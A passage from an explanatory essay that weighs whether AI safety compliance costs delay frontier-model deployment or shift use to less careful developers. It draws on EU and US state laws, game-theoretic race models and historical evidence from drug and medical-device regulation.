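# Do AI safety compliance costs slow deployment or push it toward less careful actors?

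## What are AI safety compliance costs, and what could they do to deployment?

AI safety compliance costs are what a developer spends or forgoes to meet rules meant to prevent AI models from causing serious harm. They include legal fees, audits, sales lost because a product is more restricted, release delays, and uncertainty about what a rule requires. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed such rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These costs may slow deployment, which means making a model available to the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff.

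Suppose a rule requires a developer to test each new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and to delay its release until the results are acceptable. Supporters of the rule expect a safer model a few weeks later, while opponents expect customers to sign up in the meantime with a rival that ran no such test.

Both expectations have prominent backers in the United States. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has repeatedly asked the federal government for binding rules on all frontier developers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for this outside the company. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that a strong firm is using regulation to hold off weaker ones, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's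 Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Regulation might have this effect because, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification process would require, while most start-ups and open-source developers do not.

Many of the people who build the models worry about the opposite problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Both camps accept that premise, but they disagree about whether a rule can bind the competitors as well.

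Sacks also worries that limits on access to the best American models could undercut the administration's strategy for winning the AI race, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June. The federal government had just used an export control directive, a national security measure, to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. AI developers spend time and money complying with privacy, competition and national security laws, but a delay caused by one of these laws is poor evidence about safety rules, which require different things.

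### The kinds of cost

Compliance costs come in four kinds, and a single rule usually imposes more than one.

Administrative costs cover documents, filings, fees and audits. New York will make the largest developers register with a new state office and pay a share of its expenses. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert, the law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may not know AI safety and safety researchers may never have run a formal audit.

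Substantive costs come from changing the product or the way the company works. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, drop a feature, or spend more on protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could use to run the model if they copied them. The money or performance a developer gives up to make a model safer is also called a "safety tax".

Delay costs are the sales, users and technical lead that a developer loses while a finished model waits for release. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, can cause delay even though it sets no waiting period. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer identifies a model's risks, estimates them, compares them with limits it set beforehand, adds safeguards, and repeats the cycle until every risk is acceptable. It should release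 the model only then, so the length of the wait depends on the test results. California and New York require less, since a developer may publish the required report on the day of release. A government review before release, such as the voluntary one that a June 2026 executive order set up, can also cause delay.

Firms also face uncertainty about what they must do. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither law requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. New York's regulator may also add reporting requirements later, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. A cautious firm may respond by doing more than the law requires or by delaying a product until the requirements are clearer.

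These costs can trade off against each other, and a long, detailed rulebook can cost less to comply with than a short, vague one. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice sets out the procedure at length, and a company that signs it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume that a firm following the Code is obeying the Act. CSET expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than firms that prove compliance some other way.

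Compliance costs also differ in what makes them grow. A company-wide safety framework takes about as much work to write for a million users as for a billion. Each new or substantially modified model needs its own transparency report, so developers that release often spend the most on these reports. Screening users' requests for signs of weapons work adds a cost to every request. Costs that grow with use raise prices or reduce profit margins. Fixed costs don't change the expense of serving another customer, but they affect whether a firm enters the market. If compliance cost a flat $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.01% at one earning $50 billion.

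### What the costs could do

In the simplest case, firms cover the cost out of profit or through slightly higher prices and release on the same schedule. This is most likely where a rule requires what firms already do. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53, the California law, codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Latham & Watkins expects developers that comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. Compliance may also cost little because the rule changes little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their published commitments.

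A second possibility is that compliance costs delay deployment, so the model comes out later or reaches fewer countries or customers at first. Meanwhile, users go without any benefits it would have brought, and the developer has more time to find faults.

Displacement is the movement of an activity to a country, firm, product or channel that a rule does not cover. Brookings reports a worry that developers will avoid SB 53 without relocating, by training models just under its size threshold or arranging their business to stay below its revenue threshold. Relocating may do little to avoid a rule. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas but kept its New York customers would still have to comply. In Europe, according to CSET, developers are unlikely to train a separate model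 for each jurisdiction just to avoid the AI Act, because training a model at this scale costs so much.

The last result is concentration, where small firms leave the market or never enter and the established ones gain share.

One rule can have all of these effects at once. In the bioweapon example, the biggest lab might pay for the tests and release its model three weeks late. During the delay, some of its customers might switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A smaller company might decide that a model big enough to fall under the rule is no longer worth training. Whether the public ends up safer depends on how many customers switch and what they switch to. If the smaller company's testing was poor, its exit could reduce harm, while leaving buyers with less choice and higher prices.

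### What counts as less careful

A less careful actor here is a developer or deployer whose product causes more expected harm per unit of use than the product it replaces. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Researchers can't observe expected harm directly, so they rely on indirect signs of it.

Published safety frameworks are the easiest sign to collect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three efforts to grade companies' practices. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, which checks companies against safety promises they made in 2024, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse. The group SaferAI rates companies'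 risk management. All three mostly grade procedure, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it.

Tests by outsiders examine the product more directly, but they depend on the access the developer grants and on which dangers the testers think to look for. The Illinois audit will not overcome these limits, because it examines whether the company complied with the law. Incident records would be the most direct evidence if they were complete, but a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and a popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one. The new state laws will not let outsiders compare companies either, because New York and California will publish only anonymised summaries of the incident reports they receive.

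None of these measures treats a developer's nationality, size or release method as a substitute for evidence. Given the market leaders' grades, a customer who leaves one of them does not necessarily move to a less careful developer. Small developers usually have less capable models, which limits the damage those models can do, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. Open weights are a specific concern because the developer cannot recall the model or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. How much that matters depends on what the model can do, and an open model that can only summarise documents is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

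### What the rules require

The three state laws share most of their wording, and the EU's rules are similar but apply more widely. All four use thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The states set theirs at 10²⁶ operations. They place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

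| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above 10²³ operations; heavier duties above 10²⁵ | Above 10²³: transparency and copyright. Above 10²⁵: also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, security | August 2, 2025 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
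| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds, for models with a New York link | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration and fees; no whistleblower clause | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
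| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds, for models with an Illinois link | As New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more types of harm than any US state law. The EU's AI Office can place a model in the stricter class even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Developers who follow the Code of Practice must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set it in advance. Article 101 of the Act, which provides for fines, took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties.

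The main duty under the state laws is for large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The laws also cover models that are never sold, because large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

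Smaller frontier developers must also provide transparency reports and incident reports, but California's penalty clause, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, names only large developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded a cut in those penalties from $10 million to $1 million before enactment. New York also reduced its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

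Early drafts of the California and New York bills also required outside review, but the final texts did not, according to CSIS. Illinois kept the requirement and became the first state to mandate independent annual audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### How many models the state laws reach

Brookings states that no current model meets California's threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. This was already wrong when SB 53 became law in September 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released that February, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It labels the estimate high-precision, and the model would still be above the threshold if the estimate were four times too high. Brookings also counts five to eight companies under the law, which is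 hard to reconcile with its claim that no model qualifies.

The count is less certain for developers other than xAI, because they often don't disclose their compute. CSIS names three models above the threshold as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, though it calls the Opus figure speculative. Newer models are probably well above the threshold. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, assuming three months on about 300 megawatts of chips. This is an outsider's guess, but it would have to be about ten times too high for the state laws not to cover Mythos.

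A newer model is not always bigger, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training. The state laws also count compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a pretraining figure alone cannot show that a model falls outside them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

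## When does displacement cancel the safety gain?

Displacement cancels the safety gain when the extra harm from users switching to less careful developers exceeds the harm the rule prevents among users who stay. The outcome depends on how much safer the rule makes the regulated products, how much use it drives away, how much of that use moves to alternatives, and how dangerous those alternatives are.

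Say regulated firms supply Q units of use (a unit might be one customer's use for a year), each with an expected harm of h₀. A safety rule cuts the harm to h₁ per unit but costs the firms D units of use. A share L of the lost use, known as the leakage rate, reappears with outsiders, whose products cause a harm of hᵤ per unit. The other lost customers go without. Total harm falls if:

(Q − D)h₁ + L·D·hᵤ < Q·h₀

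Suppose 100 units each cause a harm of 1, and outsiders' products are three times as harmful. A rule that cuts harm per unit by 30% but drives away 10 units leaves 90 units at 0.7 each, for a total of 63. If all 10 lost units go to outsiders, they add 30, bringing the total to 93, which is still below the original 100. Outsiders' products would have to be 3.7 times as harmful as the original units to cancel the gain.

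A weaker and more burdensome rule does worse. If it cuts harm per unit by only 5% and drives away 20 units, the remaining 80 cause a harm of 76. Each leaked unit adds 3, so total harm exceeds 100 if more than 8 of the 20 lost units leak, a leakage rate above 0.4. At full leakage, total harm rises to 136.

Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even leakage rate:

L* = [Q·h₀ − (Q − D)h₁] ÷ (D·hᵤ)

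The table gives this rate for other rules, again assuming outsiders are three times as harmful. "None" means the rule reduces harm even if every lost customer goes to an outsider.

| Share of use driven away | Rule cuts harm per unit by 5% | Rule cuts it by 30% | Rule cuts it by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | None | None |
| 10% | 48% | None | None |
| 20% | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| 40% | 36% | 48% | 58% |

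Every figure in the table is at least 1/3 because each lost unit removes a harm of 1 and adds back 3L. A leakage rate below 1/3 therefore cannot make things worse, however many customers leave. In general, this threshold is h₀/hᵤ, so it drops to 10% if outsiders are ten times as harmful. Leakage rates measured in other industries are of little use without an estimate of how much more harmful the outsiders are.

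A low leakage rate can also make a poor rule look good. With no leakage, the weaker rule above cuts total harm by 24, but only 4 of that comes from safer products. The other 20 comes from people no longer using AI.

### What the calculation leaves out

Those people presumably used AI because it helped them, and the inequality does not include what they lose. If each unit of use brought a benefit of 5, the weaker rule would avoid 24 in harm but lose 100 in benefits. A full assessment would subtract these losses, along with any benefits that switchers lose because the outsider's product is worse.

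Catastrophic risk isn't proportional to use. If two developers' models each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, moving a tenth of the customers from one to the other may change neither figure. Which customers move matters more than how many. A safeguard that blocks help with pathogens inconveniences few people, but the rare user who wants a weapon has the strongest reason to look for another model. Such users could account for a tiny share of total use but most of the danger, if the other model is capable enough to help them. Customers also bring revenue, which a less careful developer could spend on training a stronger model.

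Finally, the inequality leaves out the value of extra time. A delay may let testers find a fault, or let a government prepare for a new capability, before millions of people depend on the model. Whether these benefits justify waiting is a separate question, which economists have modelled.

### Which firms a rule removes

The calculation also treats all regulated firms as equally careful. If they differ, a rule's effect depends on which firms lose customers, and that depends on enforcement.

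Suppose two firms each sell 50 units. The careful firm's product causes a harm of 0.5 per unit and the careless firm's causes 1.5, for a total of 100. A new standard costs $10 million a year to meet. The careful firm already spends $8 million on the required work, so it must spend only $2 million more, while the careless firm must spend the full $10 million. If the regulator inspects both, the careless firm has to raise its prices more. If 20 units move to the careful firm as a result, total harm falls to 80, even before counting any improvement in the careless firm's product.

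Now suppose the regulator can inspect only the careful firm, which has a known address, publishes its methods and sells to large companies. The careless firm sells from abroad under an untraceable name. The careful firm pays its extra $2 million and the careless one pays nothing. If 20 units move from the careful firm to the careless one, harm rises to 120. The standard and the number of customers who switch are the same as before, but enforcing the standard only on visible firms has moved business away from the safer one.

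Weak penalties can have a similar effect even when firms hide nothing. A firm that cares only about profit complies when compliance costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. With a fine of $1 million and a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $200,000. If compliance costs $500,000, that firm would take the risk, while a conscientious competitor would pay to comply.

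The state laws on frontier models could also disadvantage careful developers, because they hold each large developer to a safety framework that it largely wrote itself. A company that promises detailed tests is more likely to break a promise than one that promises little, so a regulator that only compared conduct with promises would tend to fine the more ambitious company.

### How rivals respond

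So far the outsiders' harm, hᵤ, has been a fixed number. In practice, a rule that slows one developer may change how careful its rivals choose to be. Researchers have studied this with game theory, mostly in models of a race to build a powerful AI system first.

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, or how much each minds losing to another.

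Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(e·n), so teams settle at that level of safety, or at complete safety if the figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

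With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving e, the enmity between teams, removes the two-team risk entirely. In this example, the two-team risk rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because the leader can then choose only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows, and that lead is often small.

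The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to calculate the effect of a rule that binds only one team, though they do not consider that case. If a law forces one of the two teams that each chose 0.5 to adopt complete safety, the other team wins with probability 1 − s²/2, where s is its own safety level. It gains from winning only if its AI is safe, so it picks the s that maximises s(1 − s²/2), which is about 0.82. It wins two races out of three, yet it takes more care than before because it has less need to cut corners to stay ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

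This result depends on what the rival believes. The unregulated team in the example knows how dangerous its AI is and doesn't want a disaster. If it instead thought the danger was imaginary and took no precautions, the rule would raise the chance of disaster from 93% to 100%. The careful team would choose a safety level of 1/3 without the rule, to keep some chance of winning, but could never win with it. So people who agree on everything else about a one-sided rule can still disagree about whether it helps, because they disagree about how seriously the unregulated developers take the risk.

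The model makes other strong assumptions. One team takes the whole prize, precautions always slow a team down, no new team can join, and the teams choose only once, so they can't watch each other and adjust.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a recent working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. It finds that firms devote a larger share to speed as more competitors enter, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and a law is one way to make that commitment credible. Firms may therefore support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to cut corners, which is a more innocent motive than the "regulatory capture" that Sacks alleges. A large developer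 could have both motives, wanting a calmer race and fewer competitors.

In both models, extra competitors usually increase the danger. So if compliance costs push small developers out, safety would likely improve in these models, leaving aside the effects on prices and choice.

### When a rule is unnecessary or too strict

A race doesn't always call for regulation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, looked for the conditions under which it does. Their developers choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whichever choice pays better. Unsafe developers work s times as fast, but with probability p a setback costs them everything they have gained. (Here s means speed, not safety.)

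When the race is short and the final prize outweighs any income along the way, two competing safe developers can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so they earn the prize at s times the rate, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better working safely if (1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.

An individual developer has a weaker incentive to work safely, because a safe developer loses to an unsafe one. If a rival is equally likely to choose either, the expected payoff from unsafe work is 3(1 − p)s times that from safe work. Safe behaviour therefore spreads by itself only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

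If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are a 33% and a 78% risk of a setback. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being required to. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely but drift towards unsafe work, so regulation can help. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk, and enforcing safety would leave developers worse off on average.

These boundaries shift when safety work takes less time. If unsafe developers are only 1.1 times as fast as safe ones, the lower threshold drops from 33% to 9%, so a rule that causes less delay is worth having at much lower levels of risk.

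In a long race, income earned along the way matters more, and Han and colleagues find conditions where developers are too cautious for the common good. They conclude that a regulator needs to know how long the race will last, which is hard to find out in advance. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the careless developer, although an extension covers setbacks that hurt everyone. The 33% threshold is too high for harms to bystanders because it reflects only what developers could lose. The title of the 2020 journal version describes the race as "idealised".

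### When costs rise for everyone

A compliance cost that falls on all developers acts somewhat like a higher price for one of their inputs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines a rise in the price of compute. In its model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. More performance raises the developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

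Performance p and safety s follow these formulas, where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute spent on each:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive a developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves results. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

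For identical developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if it is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 1.5, s falls by 16%, because the system becomes harder to control faster than the safety work improves. Cheaper compute therefore makes the race more dangerous, and a price rise makes it safer. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises s by 19%, so a price rise makes the race more dangerous.

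Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier models. Someone who expects safety to get harder as models improve has a reason to welcome a cost that falls on everyone, while someone who expects better models to be easier to control has a reason to oppose it. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors also find that restricting resources can backfire. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may let firms spend more on safety as well as on speed.

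Jensen and colleagues also let the price differ between developers. This is closer to displacement, since a rule that binds only one developer gives its rival a relative advantage, much as a subsidy would. In their model, a moderate subsidy to one developer often makes disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it unlikely because nobody else can compete and the recipient can spend freely on safety.

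If one developer expects a disaster to be worse than its rival does, subsidising the less careful rival is safer than subsidising the more careful developer under many of the values tested. A careless developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up, whereas a careful one mostly keeps its standards. The race therefore doesn't necessarily become more dangerous when a careful developer loses ground.

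Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer at selected values and accepted a claim if it held at every value they tried, so these findings are less firm than a proof. The model also fixes the number of developers, so it cannot represent a start-up that enters because a rule has slowed the leader, or a firm that gives up. Their assumption that safety improves steadily with compute has much less evidence behind it than the same assumption about performance.

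A 2021 paper by Han and co-authors compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both can reduce risk, but only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. Jensen and colleagues object that the comparison leaves out other countries, which may regulate too little to outcompete their rivals.

### Weak rules on downstream firms

Safety can also fall even if no customers leave. Many AI products are built by two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a use such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety rule on the second company can lead the first to do less to make its model safe.

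In their simplest example, a product's revenue equals its safety level, so a product with safety 0.5 earns 0.5. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. The model developer moves first and raises safety from zero, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. The downstream company then raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of its own increase. Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

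Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5. The model developer can then contribute nothing, knowing that the downstream company must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The downstream company supplies it because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The model developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls to 0.49.

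That is a small drop, but a looser rule causes a larger one. With these numbers, the developer prefers to contribute nothing once the legal minimum exceeds 0.375, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer does better by ignoring the rule. A minimum of 0.5 or above prevents any drop in safety.

Binding both companies reverses the result. If the law requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because their promises would not be believable without the law. Once the developer had done its part, the downstream company would earn more by adding only 0.25, and the developer knows this in advance.

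The full model also lets the companies invest in performance. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues extended their general proof of backfiring to this case. They showed that if costs are quadratic, as in the example, and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule, then some weak rule on the downstream company backfires. Backfiring can also occur when a rule applies to both companies but requires too little. It doesn't occur when the rule applies only to the model developer.

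The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the paper. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that "weak" means a standard no higher than what the companies would have reached anyway, and says that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The proof shows that harmful rules exist but does not estimate how common they are or how large their effects are. It also assumes a single downstream company. If a downstream company could choose among several model developers, it might drop one that left it all the safety work. The proof further assumes that the downstream company can never make the model less safe, although fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) sometimes does.

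California, New York and Illinois put their frontier safety duties on model developers, so those duties do not trigger this mechanism. It is a greater concern for laws that regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical software, but not the underlying models. The EU AI Act regulates both model developers and companies that build applications, so its effect here depends on how demanding each set of duties is.

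### When slower adoption is worth its cost

In the race models, delay is mainly a competitive handicap. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers its benefits, using a model economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

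Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will happen. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 such years, the estimated chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 8%.

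A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it. Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore adopt early, and the others should wait. At first, a disaster has a 1% chance of arriving in any year, and half the sectors using the technology could not stop. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

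With growth of 3.8%, the best adoption path is slower still, at almost 60 years. Although faster growth makes the technology better, it also increases the damage from a disaster and makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. This holds only when the potential damage is large. If it would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

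Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if the government knew the damage in each sector. The government could also improve on no regulation with a cruder policy, letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and banning the technology elsewhere until it has a better record.

The weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt it for simplicity, and argue that people can notice many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that society might learn from early use, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. If rules could prevent misuse directly, faster adoption might be best. They call the uncertainty about their parameters "huge", so the 40 and 60 years are only illustrative.

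For AI safety rules, the model supports a delay that produces evidence about a step that is hard to undo. Waiting three weeks for test results fits that description better than waiting as long for a signature. The case for delay is also stronger for an open-weight release than for an AI system on the developer's own servers, which the developer can withdraw in an afternoon.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with no foreign competitors. If an unregulated developer releases a comparable AI system while a rule is delaying deployment, the danger arises anyway, so how long the rule can delay it depends on how far behind that developer is.

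## How much have safety rules slowed other technologies?

Theory can show when a delay is worthwhile, but not how much delay a real rule causes. Researchers have tried to measure such delays in medicine and nuclear power, which have had strict safety rules for decades. This is hard because they have to estimate what would have happened without the rules.

### Drugs after 1962

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviewed new drugs for safety. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an early study of what the extra requirement cost.

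Peltzman counted "new chemical entities", meaning drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year in the US from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to Stanford University teaching notes that reproduce his figures. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so Peltzman used a statistical model of the earlier market to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced under the old rules. The prediction was 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article from FDAReview.org, a website critical of the agency. On these figures, the US lost about 25 new drugs a year, or 60%.

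The FDA blamed the drop in new drugs on a shortage of research opportunities, but that fits poorly with the timing. Introductions rose slightly through the 1950s, reached 44 a year in 1959–62, and then fell to 17 a year over the next four years. The timing doesn't show how much of the drop came from the law and how much from the thalidomide scandal, which gave companies and doctors their own reasons to be careful.

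A more serious objection is that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. The law was meant to keep such drugs off the market, so a lower count could mean that it succeeded. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, Peltzman estimated what consumers gained from having fewer ineffective drugs on sale and compared it with what they lost from missing effective ones. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, report that he concluded the law harmed consumers by reducing access to drugs without giving them better information.

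The conclusion depends on how valuable the missing drugs would have been. Even if nine in ten were useless, the US would still have lost two or three useful ones a year. A single very good drug could outweigh the waste and side effects of 20 bad ones, but the count alone can't show whether any of the missing drugs was that good.

Comparisons with Britain avoid part of this problem because they concern real drugs that doctors in one country could prescribe and doctors in the other could not. British and American companies also drew on the same science, so a lack of remaining research opportunities cannot explain a gap between the two countries. The best-known gap was in heart medicine. From 1963 to 1973, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain while the FDA approved none, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. The FDA approved only two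 drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975.

Cato, a libertarian think tank, has long criticised the FDA, and heart drugs may have been an unusually bad case. Its article also reports that new managers in the FDA division that handled these drugs cleared much of the backlog and brought the US closer to other countries while the 1962 requirement still applied, which is a reason to put less of the blame on the law.

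The same delay can also do much more harm for some products than for others. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the costs of FDA regulation, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying the fifth drug of its kind by a few months would harm patients far less than delaying those vaccines.

### Going first with a medical device

High-risk medical devices, such as heart valve implants, also need FDA approval before sale. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern of Harvard Business School compared the first device of each new kind with the second. The first spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second. Stern estimates that the extra wait adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

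The 7.2 months are the extra time a pioneer waits compared with a follower, so they are only part of the delay from regulation. The extra wait matters for competition because a small company may run out of money during it. In Stern's 2014 version of the paper, which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

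We would expect this pattern if the longer wait deterred small firms, but it doesn't prove that the wait was the cause. A pioneer must also persuade doctors to try an unfamiliar device, which is expensive however fast the regulator works. Rogers (2023) offers more direct evidence in *Regulating the Innovators*, finding that more firms entered after the FDA relaxed its rules for certain devices.

Stern's sample also leaves out devices that the FDA never approved, and some of the slower reviews may have kept dangerous devices off the market. In a discussion hosted by IGERT, a US programme for graduate researchers, Stern noted that the result applies only to devices that won approval and stayed on the market, and that it does not show how much safety to trade for speed.

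### When testing raised demand

Safety rules can also speed up adoption if buyers are holding back because they don't know how good a product is. The best-measured case is coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery in the heart.

In the EU, private certification bodies checked that a stent was safe and performed as intended. In the US, the FDA also wanted evidence that it was effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. Manufacturers therefore tended to launch in Europe first, and some ran the American trial while European doctors were already using the product. In a 2018 revision of their paper, Grennan and Town used this overlap to compare two groups of stents in the same European hospitals between 2004 and 2013: those in American trials and those that were not.

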